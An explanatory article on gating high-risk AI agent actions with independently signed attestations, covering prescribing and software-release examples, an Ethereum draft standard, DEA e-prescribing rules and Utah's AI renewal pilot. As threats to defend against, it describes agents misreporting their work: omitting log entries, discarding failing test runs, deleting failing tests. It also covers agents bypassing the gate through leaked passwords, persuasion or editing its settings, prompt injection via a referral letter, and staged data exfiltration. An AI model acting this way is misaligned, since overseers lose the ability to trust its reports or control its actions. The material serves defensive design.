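# Independent Attestation of Preconditions for AI Agent Actions

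## What is an attested precondition?

An attested precondition is a condition that must hold before an AI agent may take a particular action, and that someone other than the agent has confirmed in a signed statement. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to do things such as send messages, edit records and move money. Attestation is meant for the few actions that can do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as prescribing a drug or releasing software to the public. Most of what agents do doesn't need it. Proposals to apply it to AI agents date mostly from 2026 and are mostly preprints with small experiments or none. They borrow from medicine and finance, which have long required evidence from several parties before a powerful person may act.

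*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), a preprint, gives the example of a clinical agent that has concluded that a patient needs a controlled drug. The agent can reason freely about the treatment, but it cannot issue the prescription. It must first collect answers from the system that holds the patient's record, a service that checks the new drug against known interactions, and a service that checks the prescriber's registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which is required for controlled drugs. Each source signs its answer with a key that the agent does not hold, so the agent cannot forge the answers. The agent passes them to a separate component, which checks them and either allows the prescription or refuses it.

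Each fact that must hold is a *precondition*. An *attestation* is a signed statement by an identified party that a stated fact holds, usually for one request and a limited time. The *attester* checks the fact and signs the statement; Salfeld-Nebgen writes "oracle", and other authors write "issuer" or "observer". The *gate* (elsewhere "hub" or "certifier") verifies the attestations and permits or refuses the action. It applies a *policy*, which is a rule written in advance. In the prescribing case, the policy requires a patient of at least 18, a clear interaction check, and a valid registration that covers the drug's legal class. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the earlier release of the medical records must also have passed through the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves it to the organisation that writes the policy to decide whether these are the right requirements.

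The gate descends from the reference monitor, which Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) described as a guard that examines every request for a file, device or process and decides whether to grant it. The guard checks who is asking, what operation they want and what the access rule allows. The gate in the prescribing case also needs information about the world outside the computer.

Attesting to a fact differs from monitoring the agent, which means watching the tools it calls and the parameters it passes. A call to the prescribing tool looks the same whether the registration behind it is valid or lapsed. Attesting also differs from identifying the agent, which establishes only who is asking. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), a preprint on a related mechanism, argues for trusting an action because of the checkable evidence that comes with it, regardless of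 where the action originated.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Letting the agent report that it has checked the registration and the interactions would take less work, and the report would often be true. But agents make mistakes, and even an accurate account of what an agent did may not show whether the condition holds. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) replayed the commands from 45 agent runs on small computer networks. In 13 runs, the resulting network failed at least one requirement of the task. A method that judged success from the commands and their immediate results approved none of the 45, so it wrongly rejected the 32 successes. A method that used fresh router observations, and checked their source and age, classified all 45 correctly. The test covered only three kinds of task, but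 the difficulty is general, because a router can accept a command without the network ending up as intended. The paper's design lets agents plan, configure and repair, but not declare their own success.

An agent can also be misled by what it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an attacker might add a line to a referral letter saying that the interaction check is already complete. The agent could then pass the claim on without intending to deceive anyone, and the attacker would need access only to the letter.

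The agent also has a stake in the outcome. An agent tasked with getting prescriptions out finishes sooner if the checks pass. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual working paper without experiments, lists malicious objectives and over-optimisation alongside hallucination and misconfiguration as reasons an agent may break a rule or suppress the record of doing so. The component whose conduct is in question is often the one that reports on it, so Brömme calls self-reporting "useful, but insufficient".

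Sealing the agent's log does not solve this problem. A common seal is the hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain on aider, a harness for coding agents (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and records what happened). They made aider falsify its record as it was writing it in 28 runs. In 14 of them, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it only protects a record after it is written, and these records were false from the start.

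Records can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, was run exactly as released, and in 19 of 28 runs its records omitted tool calls that the model had made. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the records cannot tell which 33 are misleading.

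*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general reason as a proof. Suppose a firm claims that every email its agent sends has a valid permission. The agent sends emails *a* and *b* with permission and email *c* without, and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is then identical to the one the agent would have written if it had never sent *c*, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both cases. The claim is true only if *c* was never sent, so a rule that never errs must answer that it cannot decide. To decide, it needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway through which every message must pass.

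Organisations had the same problem with people long before they had it with software, and their usual answer is separation of duty, where one person approves a payment and another makes it. David Clark and David Wilson formalised the principle for computer systems in a 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policies, and Salfeld-Nebgen presents separate attesters as an application of it. The principle makes fraud harder for one person acting alone, but it gives little protection against two people who collude or two attesters who rely on the same faulty database.

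A live programme in Utah divides the checking differently. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. The AI system itself verifies the patient's identity and looks for contraindications, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) reports that evidence of the earlier prescription comes from photographs of its label. The system therefore checks some facts itself but relies on the patient's photographs for evidence of that prescription. A licensed practitioner then provides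 outside confirmation. About three months after launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Office had heard of no serious safety incident by then. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, though the Office judged that the guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

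### From "A says P" to P

The licensing board's signature lets the gate verify that the board made a statement, but not that the prescriber's registration is valid. Concluding that the registration is valid requires a further step, which is easy to miss. A logic from 1993 makes that step explicit.

In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues reason about *principals*, parties that can make statements, such as people, machines and cryptographic keys. "A says s" means that principal A makes statement s. "A controls s" is short for "if A says s, then s", and expresses trust in A on the truth of s. No basic axiom of the logic leads from "A says s" alone to s. Let P be the statement that the registration is valid, A the licensing board and K the board's signing key. The gate's reasoning is then as follows.

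1. K says P. (The signature on the attestation checks out under key K.)
2. K speaks for A. (The gate's list of keys assigns K to the board.)
3. So A says P.
4. A controls P. (If the board says that the registration is valid, it is valid.)
5. So P.

Cryptography establishes line 1. Line 2 holds only as long as the board keeps its key secret. Line 4 is a judgement about the board, which checking the signature cannot supply. Abadi and colleagues distinguish authentication, which determines who made a statement, from authorization, which decides whether that party is trusted *on this statement*. Trust in their logic is specific to both the party and the statement, so a licensing board may deserve trust about registrations but not about drug interactions. The logic also allows for joint signatures, where A and B together are trusted on a statement although neither is trusted alone. It does not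 account for time, however. Attestations therefore carry an expiry, since a registration that was valid at nine may be suspended by ten.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a preprint about personal archives, proves that line 4 is indispensable. Its proposition "Authenticity does not imply truth" concerns a verifier whose only evidence about a statement's content is a correct signature on it. The proof compares two worlds with the same keys and the same signed bytes, where the statement is true in one and false in the other because the signer made a mistake. The verifier receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it behaves identically and cannot be certain of being right in both. This elementary argument needs no assumption about AI.

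It has the same structure as Zhao's proof about the email log. Zhao escapes the impasse by adding an independent writer and assuming that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. That assumption serves the same purpose as line 4. Alpay and Alpay allow the signer to be wrong, so the impasse returns.

Both standards and system designs acknowledge that attestation does not guarantee truth. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for digital credentials from the web's main standards body, warns that a credential can be verifiable even if its claims are untrue. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a preprint on a gate for high-risk AI actions, notes that verifying the gate's decision establishes that it follows from the recorded inputs, but not that those inputs are accurate. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise treats the integrity of the attesters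 as an assumption on which the whole scheme depends.

Outside attestation moves the problem from trusting the agent to trusting the board. But "A controls P" is a far easier premise to defend for the board, because the board keeps the register that P is about, has not read the referral letter with the planted instruction, and gains nothing from this particular prescription. An organisation can also examine the board's reliability before any request arrives, whereas the agent may meet a new manipulation in the next document it opens. How much this helps depends on how good such reasons are for the particular attester.

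### How an attestation can fail

An attestation fails in one of three ways. In a *false confirmation*, the attester confirms P although P is false. In a *wrongful refusal*, the attester denies P, or declines to confirm it, although P is true. In *silence*, the attester gives no answer.

The premise "A controls P" rules out only false confirmation, because it covers only cases where A says P. To rely on a denial, the gate would also need the premise that A is right when A says not-P. To avoid silence, it needs an attester that answers, which depends more on keeping a service running than on truthfulness. An attester can be excellent in one respect and poor in another. For example, a cautious interaction service that flags every conceivable clash will almost never confirm falsely but will very often refuse wrongly.

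False confirmation can let a forbidden action run, while the other two block actions that may be proper. If the gate refuses whenever an attestation is missing, as Salfeld-Nebgen's does, the patient goes without the drug in either case, but the two cases support different conclusions. Zhao describes a constructed case in which an authorization server lost its log for the hour in which an agent sent an email. Permission may have been given even though no record of it survives, so the right verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation. Likewise, a lack of response from the licensing board is not evidence that the registration has lapsed.

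A failed attestation is also different from a wrong decision by the gate, which Zhang and colleagues call a *false admission* or a *false rejection*. A false confirmation of the registration doesn't lead to a false admission if the interaction service correctly refuses. And a harmful prescription can go out even when every attestation is true, if the policy omitted a relevant fact.

Each failure has one of three causes. *Error* means that the attester is honest but wrong. *Dishonesty* means that the attester knows its statement is false, or knows that it never checked. *Compromise* means that someone else has gained control of the attester's key or the systems behind it. A stolen key breaks line 2 of the derivation, because K no longer speaks for the board. Error and dishonesty break line 4, and so does an intruder who alters the register without stealing the key. Any of the causes can produce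 any of the failures, as these invented examples from the prescribing case show.

| | Error | Dishonesty | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False confirmation** | The board's online service still lists a prescriber whom the board suspended yesterday | An interaction service signs for a check that it never ran | A thief uses the board's stolen key to sign for a suspended prescriber |
| **Wrongful refusal** | The records system confuses two patients of the same name and gives the wrong age | An interaction service owned by a drug maker invents a clash with a rival's product | An intruder marks a valid registration as lapsed |
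| **Silence** | A misconfigured server drops the request | A records company withholds answers to put pressure on a customer | An intruder deletes the signing key |

The three false confirmations in the top row look the same at the gate because each has a valid signature, but they need different remedies. Replacing the signing key stops the thief but doesn't fix the out-of-date list, and updating the list faster doesn't help when the service signs without checking.

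## How do signed attestations decide whether an action runs?

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model the agent works as a courier between the attesters and the gate. A request goes through four steps.

1. *Declaration.* The agent tells the gate which action it wants. The gate issues an intent identifier, a random value that belongs to this request alone, and returns a list of the attestations that the action requires.
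2. *Collection.* The agent contacts each attester on the list. Each attester checks its own fact and signs the result together with the intent identifier.
3. *Submission.* The agent hands the attestations to the gate, which verifies them and applies the policy to the facts they contain. Unless the policy permits the action, the gate refuses it.
4. *Execution.* If the policy permits the action, the gate either carries it out or gives the agent a token, which is a signed permission for this narrow purpose. It also enters the decision in a log.

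For each governed action, the organisation publishes a "skill contract", a machine-readable file that lists the required attestations, the attesters' addresses and the format of their answers. The agent reads the file when needed, so it doesn't have to know the requirements beforehand, and the organisation can add one without changing the agent. The agent can't pick a more lenient attester, because the gate accepts only signatures that match public keys registered in advance.

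### A software release

In Salfeld-Nebgen's main example, an agent has finished a new feature and tries to release it to production, the live system that customers use. The release needs three attestations: one from the continuous integration (CI) service, which runs the automated tests; one from the code-review service, which records who approved the change; and one from a security scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities. The CI service's attestation has five fields.

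| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ci_pipeline | Tells the gate which registered public key to use |
| Intent identifier | int-7f3a | Ties the result to this request |
| Expiry | 12:05 UTC, 23 June 2026 | Sets the last moment at which the gate will accept the result |
| Payload | Tests passed: true; coverage: 94.2 | Gives the facts themselves (coverage is the percentage of the code that the tests exercise) |
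| Signature | A digital signature over the other four fields | Shows that the test service's key signed exactly these values |

The signature has to cover all four fields together so that changing any of them makes it invalid. If it covered only the payload, the agent could reuse a passing result from last week by attaching today's identifier and a later expiry.

The gate checks the signatures first, then the intent identifiers, then the expiry times, and finally whether all three attestations are present. It rejects the request if any check fails. The hypothetical cases below show which faults each check detects.

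| What the agent submits | What stops it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A test result that the agent wrote and signed itself | Signature check | The signature doesn't match the test service's registered key |
| A real test result with coverage altered from 64 to 94 | Signature check | The test service signed a different number |
| A real test result from last week's release | Intent check | It contains last week's identifier |
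| A real result for this request, handed in at 12:06 | Expiry check | It expired at 12:05 |
| Test and review results without a security scan | Completeness check | The skill contract requires all three |
| All three, with one high-severity vulnerability in the scan | Policy | The evidence is in order, but the facts don't meet the rule |
| A false result that the test service itself signed | Nothing | The gate can verify who signed, but not whether the tests really passed |

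Once the evidence has passed these checks, the gate merges the three payloads into one set of facts, which excludes the agent's own description of the release. The policy permits the release if the tests passed, coverage is at least 80 per cent, at least two reviewers approved, no review comment is unresolved, and the scanner found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. If any condition fails, it blocks the release. The same facts always produce the same decision, so an auditor can take the signed attestations from the log, rerun the policy and check whether the gate decided correctly.

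Merging the attested fields needs some care because a security scanner isn't trusted to report test results. If two attesters send a field with the same name, Salfeld-Nebgen's gate labels each copy with its source, so the scanner cannot silently overwrite the test service's answer. But if the test service leaves out coverage and the scanner supplies it, there is only one copy and the labeling rule doesn't apply. The policy would then use the scanner's number as if it came from the test service. The answer formats in the skill contract could prevent this if the gate enforces them, but the example doesn't include that check.

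Some preconditions are calculations, such as whether a dose is right for a patient's weight. For these, the model lets the agent run approved code and submit proof that the code ran correctly. The proof can be remote attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of what software is running, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and can keep its inputs hidden. In both cases, the gate compares the code with a registered and audited version. The proof covers only the calculation, so if the agent enters the wrong weight, the dose will be wrong even though the proof is valid. The weight should therefore come from a signed record.

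### What the identifier leaves open

The intent identifier prevents the agent from moving evidence between requests, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the evidence is about what the agent acts on. In the release example, the test service's payload contains a pass and a coverage figure, but nothing that identifies the software it tested. An agent could declare a release, send version A for testing and then release version B, and all four checks would pass. The prescribing example has the same gap, since the interaction service's payload contains a clear result but doesn't identify the drug or the patient.

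A simple fix is for the agent to submit a hash of the software when it declares the release. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The gate stores the hash with the intent identifier, each attester includes the hash of whatever it examined, and the gate releases that version only if the hashes match. Salfeld-Nebgen describes the identifier as binding the evidence to a specific request, so a real deployment may well do something like this, but the published example leaves it to the implementer.

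The paper's list of checks also omits a step to prevent an agent from reusing attestations. Suppose the agent submits a complete set at 12:01, gets permission, and submits the same set again at 12:03. The signatures are still valid, the identifier still matches and nothing has expired. Releasing the same software twice may do no harm, but prescribing an opioid twice could. The gate therefore has to mark each identifier as used.

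The courier arrangement also lets the agent choose which attestations to deliver. Automated tests sometimes pass or fail by chance. If a faulty version has a 5 per cent chance of passing on any one run, and the runs are independent, an agent that runs the tests 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^20). It can submit the pass and discard the failures. Every attestation that reaches the gate is authentic, and the test service has reported every result accurately. This is the omission problem from Zhao's proof about the email log, except that the agent now leaves out other parties' records instead of its own. Attesters can prevent this by sending every result directly to the gate, or by limiting the number of attempts. The limit should apply to each version of the software, because an agent can get around a per-request limit by declaring a new intent.

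### The gap between check and use

A fact may change between the attester's check and the agent's action, a risk security engineers call the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Expiry limits this risk because the agent must collect new evidence once the freshness window has closed.

A short window lowers the risk that an agent acts on an attestation that is no longer true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prescriber has a 1 per cent chance of losing their licence in any given year, spread evenly over the year. If the agent uses the attestation *t* years after the attester confirms the licence, the chance that the licence has been lost in the meantime is 1 − 0.99^*t*. With a 5-minute window (about 0.0000095 years), the risk is at most 1 in 10 million. With a 30-day window, it is up to 1 in 1,200, more than 8,000 times as high. If 100,000 prescriptions a year were each issued at the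 very end of the window, about 83 a year would be issued under a revoked licence with the 30-day window, and about one a century with the 5-minute window.

A long window is most dangerous for the prescribers whose licences most need checking, and the average hides this because revocations aren't spread evenly. A prescriber under investigation might have a 50 per cent chance of losing the licence within the year. For that prescriber, the 30-day window leaves a risk of about 1 in 18, and the 5-minute window about 1 in 150,000.

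A short window does little to reduce risk if the attester's own information is old. If the board updates its online register once a day, an answer signed a second ago may describe yesterday's licences. At the original 1 per cent rate, a day's delay carries a risk of about 1 in 36,000, hundreds of times the risk from the 5-minute window. Cutting the window to one minute would barely reduce the total risk, so the organisation would do better to get the board to update its register more often.

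An attester can't have signed the intent identifier before the agent declared its intent, because the identifier is a random value that didn't exist until then. But the check behind the signature may be older, since an attester could answer from a stored copy of yesterday's check. The example attestation has an expiry time but no field for when the check took place. Adding that field would let the gate reject old checks, provided that the attester fills it in honestly.

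Some facts don't need a short window. If a fixed version of some software passed a fixed set of tests on Monday, that will still be true on Friday, so what matters is that the result belongs to the right version. A security scan goes out of date faster because people keep finding new vulnerabilities in old code. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a short window, or a revocation check or new attestation immediately before execution. He says that expiry limits the risk but doesn't remove it. If the gate issues a token instead of acting itself, the gap lasts until the agent uses the token, so the token also needs a short expiry.

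### Binding by content on Ethereum

*ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025) is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold and move money. Salfeld-Nebgen gives each request a random number, whereas this draft binds the attestation to a fingerprint of the action itself, called the *action digest*. The digest is a hash of the contract the agent wants to call, the function within it, the exact arguments, and a value that is different each time.

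In the draft's example, an attester approves a currency swap. The agent may exchange at most 1,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, for another token, and the proceeds must go to the user's own vault. When the call arrives, the vault's contract recomputes the digest from the call it received and looks for a matching active attestation. If someone has changed the amount to 100,000 and the destination to an attacker's address, the digest changes, the contract finds no match, and the swap fails. This closes the gap between version A and version B because the approval covers the content of the action.

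Each attestation works only once because its authorisation lasts for a single transaction. In that transaction, the attester makes one call that records the attestation, switches on the temporary authorisation and has the agent's wallet perform the action. Ethereum erases the authorisation when the transaction ends. The record remains permanently for auditors, but nobody can use it to act again. An Ethereum transaction either completes as a whole or has no effect on the contracts' records, so if the action fails, Ethereum undoes everything, including the record of the attestation.

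An authorisation meant to be used once may still be used twice. It stays active until the transaction ends, and a malicious contract may be able to call the vault again before the first call has finished, which is known as reentrancy. The draft makes the vault contract's developer responsible for blocking this. The draft also has a looser mode without an action digest, in which the attester approves a whole class of actions. Li and colleagues forbid that mode for plain transfers of value and for privileged changes, because nothing in the protocol would then stop an approval for a small swap from covering a large one.

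Unlike the courier design, the draft has no expiry times and no period in which the agent carries evidence. There is still a gap between evaluation and action, because the attester evaluates the agent outside the blockchain before the transaction starts, and the draft doesn't specify how recent the evaluation must be. It also doesn't specify what the attester should check. One attester is enough to evaluate the agent and trigger the action, whereas the release example needs signatures from three separate services. The attester also has to be online for every action, or everything that depends on it stops.

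The all-or-nothing transaction is also hard to copy elsewhere, because it relies on the authorisation and the money being on the same ledger. A pharmacy's computer, for example, cannot undo a prescription that a patient has already collected. The digest is easier to reuse. A gate for prescriptions could hash the patient, drug, dose and quantity, and require every attester to sign that hash along with the random identifier.

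The draft offers two ways to look up an attestation. The first returns true or false, and a programmer can forget to act on the answer. The second makes the whole transaction fail if no attestation exists. Li and colleagues require the second for anything sensitive. This smaller feature is worth copying because refusal by default then doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to check the answer.

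### Going around the gate

These checks are useless if the agent can perform the action without going through the gate. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a layer that authorises agents' actions just before they run, and describes it as mandatory and "non-bypassable". Salfeld-Nebgen's premise that the agent holds no authority to execute governed actions implies the same requirement. But software can't guarantee this on its own, because the organisation that installs it must also close every other route to the same result.

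The release example has several such routes. A developer may have left a deployment password in a file that the agent can read. If the company's systems automatically deploy any change merged into the main branch, an agent with permission to merge can release software without requesting a release. An administrator can usually release software by hand, and an agent may be able to persuade one to do it. An agent with access to the gate's settings could lower the coverage requirement to zero or register its own key as the test service's, and the gate, still working as designed, would then approve whatever the agent wanted.

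The check is harder to bypass when the production system itself performs it. If that system refuses any release without a valid token from the gate, a stolen deployment password is not enough to push a release. The Ethereum draft takes a similar approach, in which the contract that holds the money also checks for the attestation. If the check happens only in the software that passes on the agent's tool calls, any route that avoids that software also avoids the check. An organisation can detect bypasses by comparing the production system's own list of releases with the gate's log, since any release missing from the log bypassed the gate. This comparison finds the bypass only after the release has happened, which is useful when engineers can roll back a faulty release but much less useful when a payment has left the country.

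### What the tests show so far

Little evidence exists yet on how well such gates work. Salfeld-Nebgen has had a proof-of-concept implementation online since May 2026, but his paper reports no experiments and gives no figures for how many attacks the gate stops, how many legitimate requests it refuses, or how much time it adds. He concedes that fetching several attestations for each action takes time and engineering work, and may be disproportionate for routine operations.

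*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a related, falsifiable hypothesis that a single piece of cryptographic evidence can tie together an agent, a concrete request, its context and compliance with a policy without revealing private details. For example, a gate could confirm that a patient meets an age requirement without receiving the patient's age. In support, the preprint fits an existing prototype based on zero-knowledge proofs to its definition. This shows that such a system can be built, but not how well it would resist attacks.

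The preprint also separates evidence that a request was authorised from evidence that the action took place. Li and colleagues' draft likewise requires separate confirmation that the action succeeded, because with one common type of Ethereum wallet, the outer call can finish without an error even though the action inside it failed. Zhang and colleagues' replay of 45 network runs remains the nearest thing to a measurement. It supports relying on fresh outside evidence about outcomes, but it didn't test whether an agent could defeat a gate.

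### Policies, coverage and plans

Even a gate that works perfectly enforces only what its policy specifies. The release policy allows any number of medium-severity vulnerabilities and allows up to a fifth of the code to go untested. It specifies the action but not which agent may request it or which system the release is for, so any agent that can gather the evidence qualifies. That fits the idea of governing actions instead of agents, but an organisation might still want to stop the agent responsible for its website from releasing payroll software.

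A subtler problem with the prescribing policy is that one attester's answer can switch off another's check, which gives the first attester more power than the list of requirements suggests. The policy requires the prescriber's registration to cover the drug's legal class only if the drug is a controlled substance, and in the example the interaction service reports whether it is. If that service wrongly lists an opioid as uncontrolled, the gate skips the class requirement, even if the registration service has correctly reported that the prescriber isn't authorised for opioids. It would be safer to always require the class check, or to take the drug's class from the official schedule.

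The gate also has no effect on actions that nobody has put on the list. According to Salfeld-Nebgen, the organisation must decide which actions to govern before it installs the gate. This is hard because one outcome can have many causes. For example, a company may govern software releases but not configuration changes, even though a configuration change can switch on dormant code already in production. Governing everything would avoid that gap, but few organisations would accept the delay to routine work.

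A harmful plan can also get through the gate if each of its steps is permitted. Suppose an agent wants to steal customer data. Its first release adds a log of what customers type, which helps with debugging. The second adds a tool that sends logs to an outside analysis service, and the third changes the service's address. Each release passes its tests, gets two approvals and has a clean scan. The gate correctly applies its policy and permits all three, and customer data starts to leak. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his model doesn't prevent this, and compares it with a physician who follows every procedure in writing a prescription for an illegitimate purpose. He still presents the model as particularly relevant to rogue agents, which pursue hostile aims while staying within their permissions. The gate does stop these agents, but only when their plans depend on a precondition that is false,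 for example because a registration has lapsed.

The gate can partly account for earlier actions. After each governed action it issues a signed receipt, and a later policy can require that receipt, as the prescribing policy does for the medical records of transferred patients. Receipts are less reliable for checking that a step did not happen, because the agent can withhold the receipt for, say, an earlier opioid prescription in the same month. The gate would have to search its own log instead, and it would still miss a prescription that went through another clinic's gate. Even a complete history shows only what the agent did, so someone has to work out what the three releases are for to recognise them as a theft. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests human review for novel or unusual patterns.

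## Who is in a position to attest to which facts?

Before an organisation registers anyone's public key with the gate, it has to decide whose statement it will accept for each fact. Salfeld-Nebgen assumes that every precondition has an authoritative source that is independent and well run. Three tests help check that assumption for a given attester and fact.

- *Observation.* The attester can find out whether the fact holds, so its answer would change if the fact changed.
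- *Standing.* A law, a contract or the organisation's own policy makes the attester the party that settles the fact or certifies it to others.
- *Control.* Neither the agent nor its operator (the organisation that runs the agent) can determine the attester's answer.

A licensing board passes all three tests on whether a doctor's licence is valid. It fails the observation test on whether the doctor examined the patient this morning, because its register would be the same either way. A website that copies the register every night can observe the licence's status fairly well, but it has no standing, because the register prevails if the two disagree. A hospital's drug-interaction service may be accurate and officially appointed, but it fails the control test if the hospital also runs the agent, because the same administrators can change both the service and the agent.

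An authority can make some facts true by deciding them, but it can only report others. When a board suspends a licence, its decision makes the licence invalid, so the board can hardly be wrong about the licence's status, although its website may be out of date. A laboratory that certifies a patient's kidney function can be wrong, because it is reporting something that was true or false before it ran the test. Most facts in medicine and software likewise don't depend on any authority's decision.

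### Four kinds of attester

| Attester | What it can know | What it signs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of record, such as a licensing board | The contents of its own register | This registration is valid as of 9:00 today | The online copy lags behind a decision |
| Measuring system, such as a test runner or security scanner | The result of a set procedure on a given object | These tests passed on the software with this hash | The procedure misses a fault |
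| Counterparty, such as a patient, supplier or pharmacy | Its own consent, its own details and what it received | We agree to this order | It forgets, or answers in its own favour |
| Hardware, such as a security chip | Which software a machine loaded | These were the measurements when the check took place | The approved software works on false data |

Authorities of record usually pass the control test easily, but they can observe little. An organisation may infer more from their registers than the registers record, for example by treating a valid licence as evidence that a doctor is competent in a particular specialty.

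Measuring systems are more vulnerable to the agent's control, because the agent may be able to change what they measure. Suppose a coding agent can edit the test suite as well as the software, and it deletes the one test that fails. The test runner then correctly reports that every test passed. The agent can do this without access to the runner's signing key. An organisation can prevent this by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, and by having the runner sign a hash of the tests along with the hash of the software.

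A counterparty is normally outside the operator's control but has its own interests. A supplier is the best source on which bank account it wants a customer to pay into, and asking it through a known channel would expose a forged invoice that had fooled the agent. But it is a poor source on whether the goods arrived, because it gets paid if the customer believes they did. The customer's own warehouse is a better source on delivery, provided the purchasing agent can't write to the warehouse's records.

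### Controlled drugs in the United States

Electronic prescribing of controlled drugs in the US already depends on several parties vouching for different facts. The Drug Enforcement Administration set out the rules in 2010 in 21 CFR Part 1311.

A doctor in private practice first proves their identity to an outside company that meets federal standards for identity checks, and obtains a two-factor login. The factors can be any two of something the doctor knows, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a device separate from the computer. A hospital may check its doctors' identities itself, but a separate department must then give them access to the prescribing software.

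In a private practice, two people grant access together. At least one of them verifies that the doctor's DEA registration and state licence are current. One enters the permission, and the other, who must hold a DEA registration, confirms it with their own two-factor login.

An assistant may fill in a prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. The software displays the patient, the drug and the other details, with a notice that completing the login legally signs the prescription. Once the doctor completes the login, the software usually adds a digital signature to the record with its own key, although a doctor may use a personal key instead. A signature made with the software's key shows that the software recorded a completed login, so its value depends on the software. The DEA therefore requires the software's maker to obtain an outside audit or certification before anyone uses the product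 for controlled drugs. The maker must repeat the audit or certification every two years, or sooner if it changes a relevant function.

The identity company can establish who the doctor is but has no authority to say whether they may prescribe. The DEA decides that, and the practice reports the decision to the software. The practice's report is probably the least reliable step, because the practice benefits if the doctor can work. The second person makes a false entry harder, though both people may answer to the same owner.

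The practice verifies the doctor's DEA registration when it grants access, not each time the doctor prescribes. It must withdraw access on the day it discovers that the DEA has suspended or revoked the registration, but until then the software may keep accepting the doctor's signature. Salfeld-Nebgen's example uses a fresh attestation for each prescription, which would close most of this gap, but the 2010 rules don't provide for one.

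These checks don't cover whether the patient needs the drug. A separate DEA rule makes the doctor responsible for that and gives the pharmacist a corresponding responsibility. An AI agent could presumably do the assistant's part, but the rules require doctors to keep sole possession of the login device and not share the password, so there is no obvious lawful way to let an agent sign.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

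The DEA rules don't apply to Utah's Doctronic programme, because it excludes controlled drugs. Other state and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The AI system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list, which began with 192 entries. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The planned checks appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the state posts this document as the final agreement.

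| Condition | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is who they claim to be | An outside identity company | Identity proofing to a federal standard |
| A licensed provider prescribed the drug to this patient | Doctronic's AI system | The patient's photograph of the label or bottle |
| No newer prescription has replaced it | Doctronic's AI system | Records from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between prescribers and pharmacies |
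| The drug still works and causes no new side effects, interactions or allergies | Doctronic's AI system | The patient's answers in an interview |
| Renewal is clinically appropriate | Doctronic's AI system, and in the first phase a physician | All of the above |

Under the agreement, an outside company verifies the patient's identity, although Medical Economics described the AI system as doing so. The only other outside source of facts about the individual patient is Surescripts, which supplies records but doesn't judge whether the renewal is safe. Doctronic's own system does the rest of the checking, so for most of the clinical conditions the programme relies on a checker that fails the control test.

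Physicians compensate for this at first by reviewing every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review each renewal afterwards, and after that they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals a month. In those later phases Doctronic's system would act as the agent, the main attester and the gate, unless it referred the case to a physician, or the patient or pharmacist asked for one.

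The Surescripts record can also fail the observation test, depending on the question. It is a good source on what a pharmacy dispensed but a poor one on whether the patient should still be taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts it with a full health record, which may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses such as kidney disease. A health record may also show that a hospital stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

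The memorandum defends the programme on the grounds that ordinary medicine often makes do with the same evidence. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from dispensing history alone, and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. The programme also treats chronic disease, where changes over time matter most.

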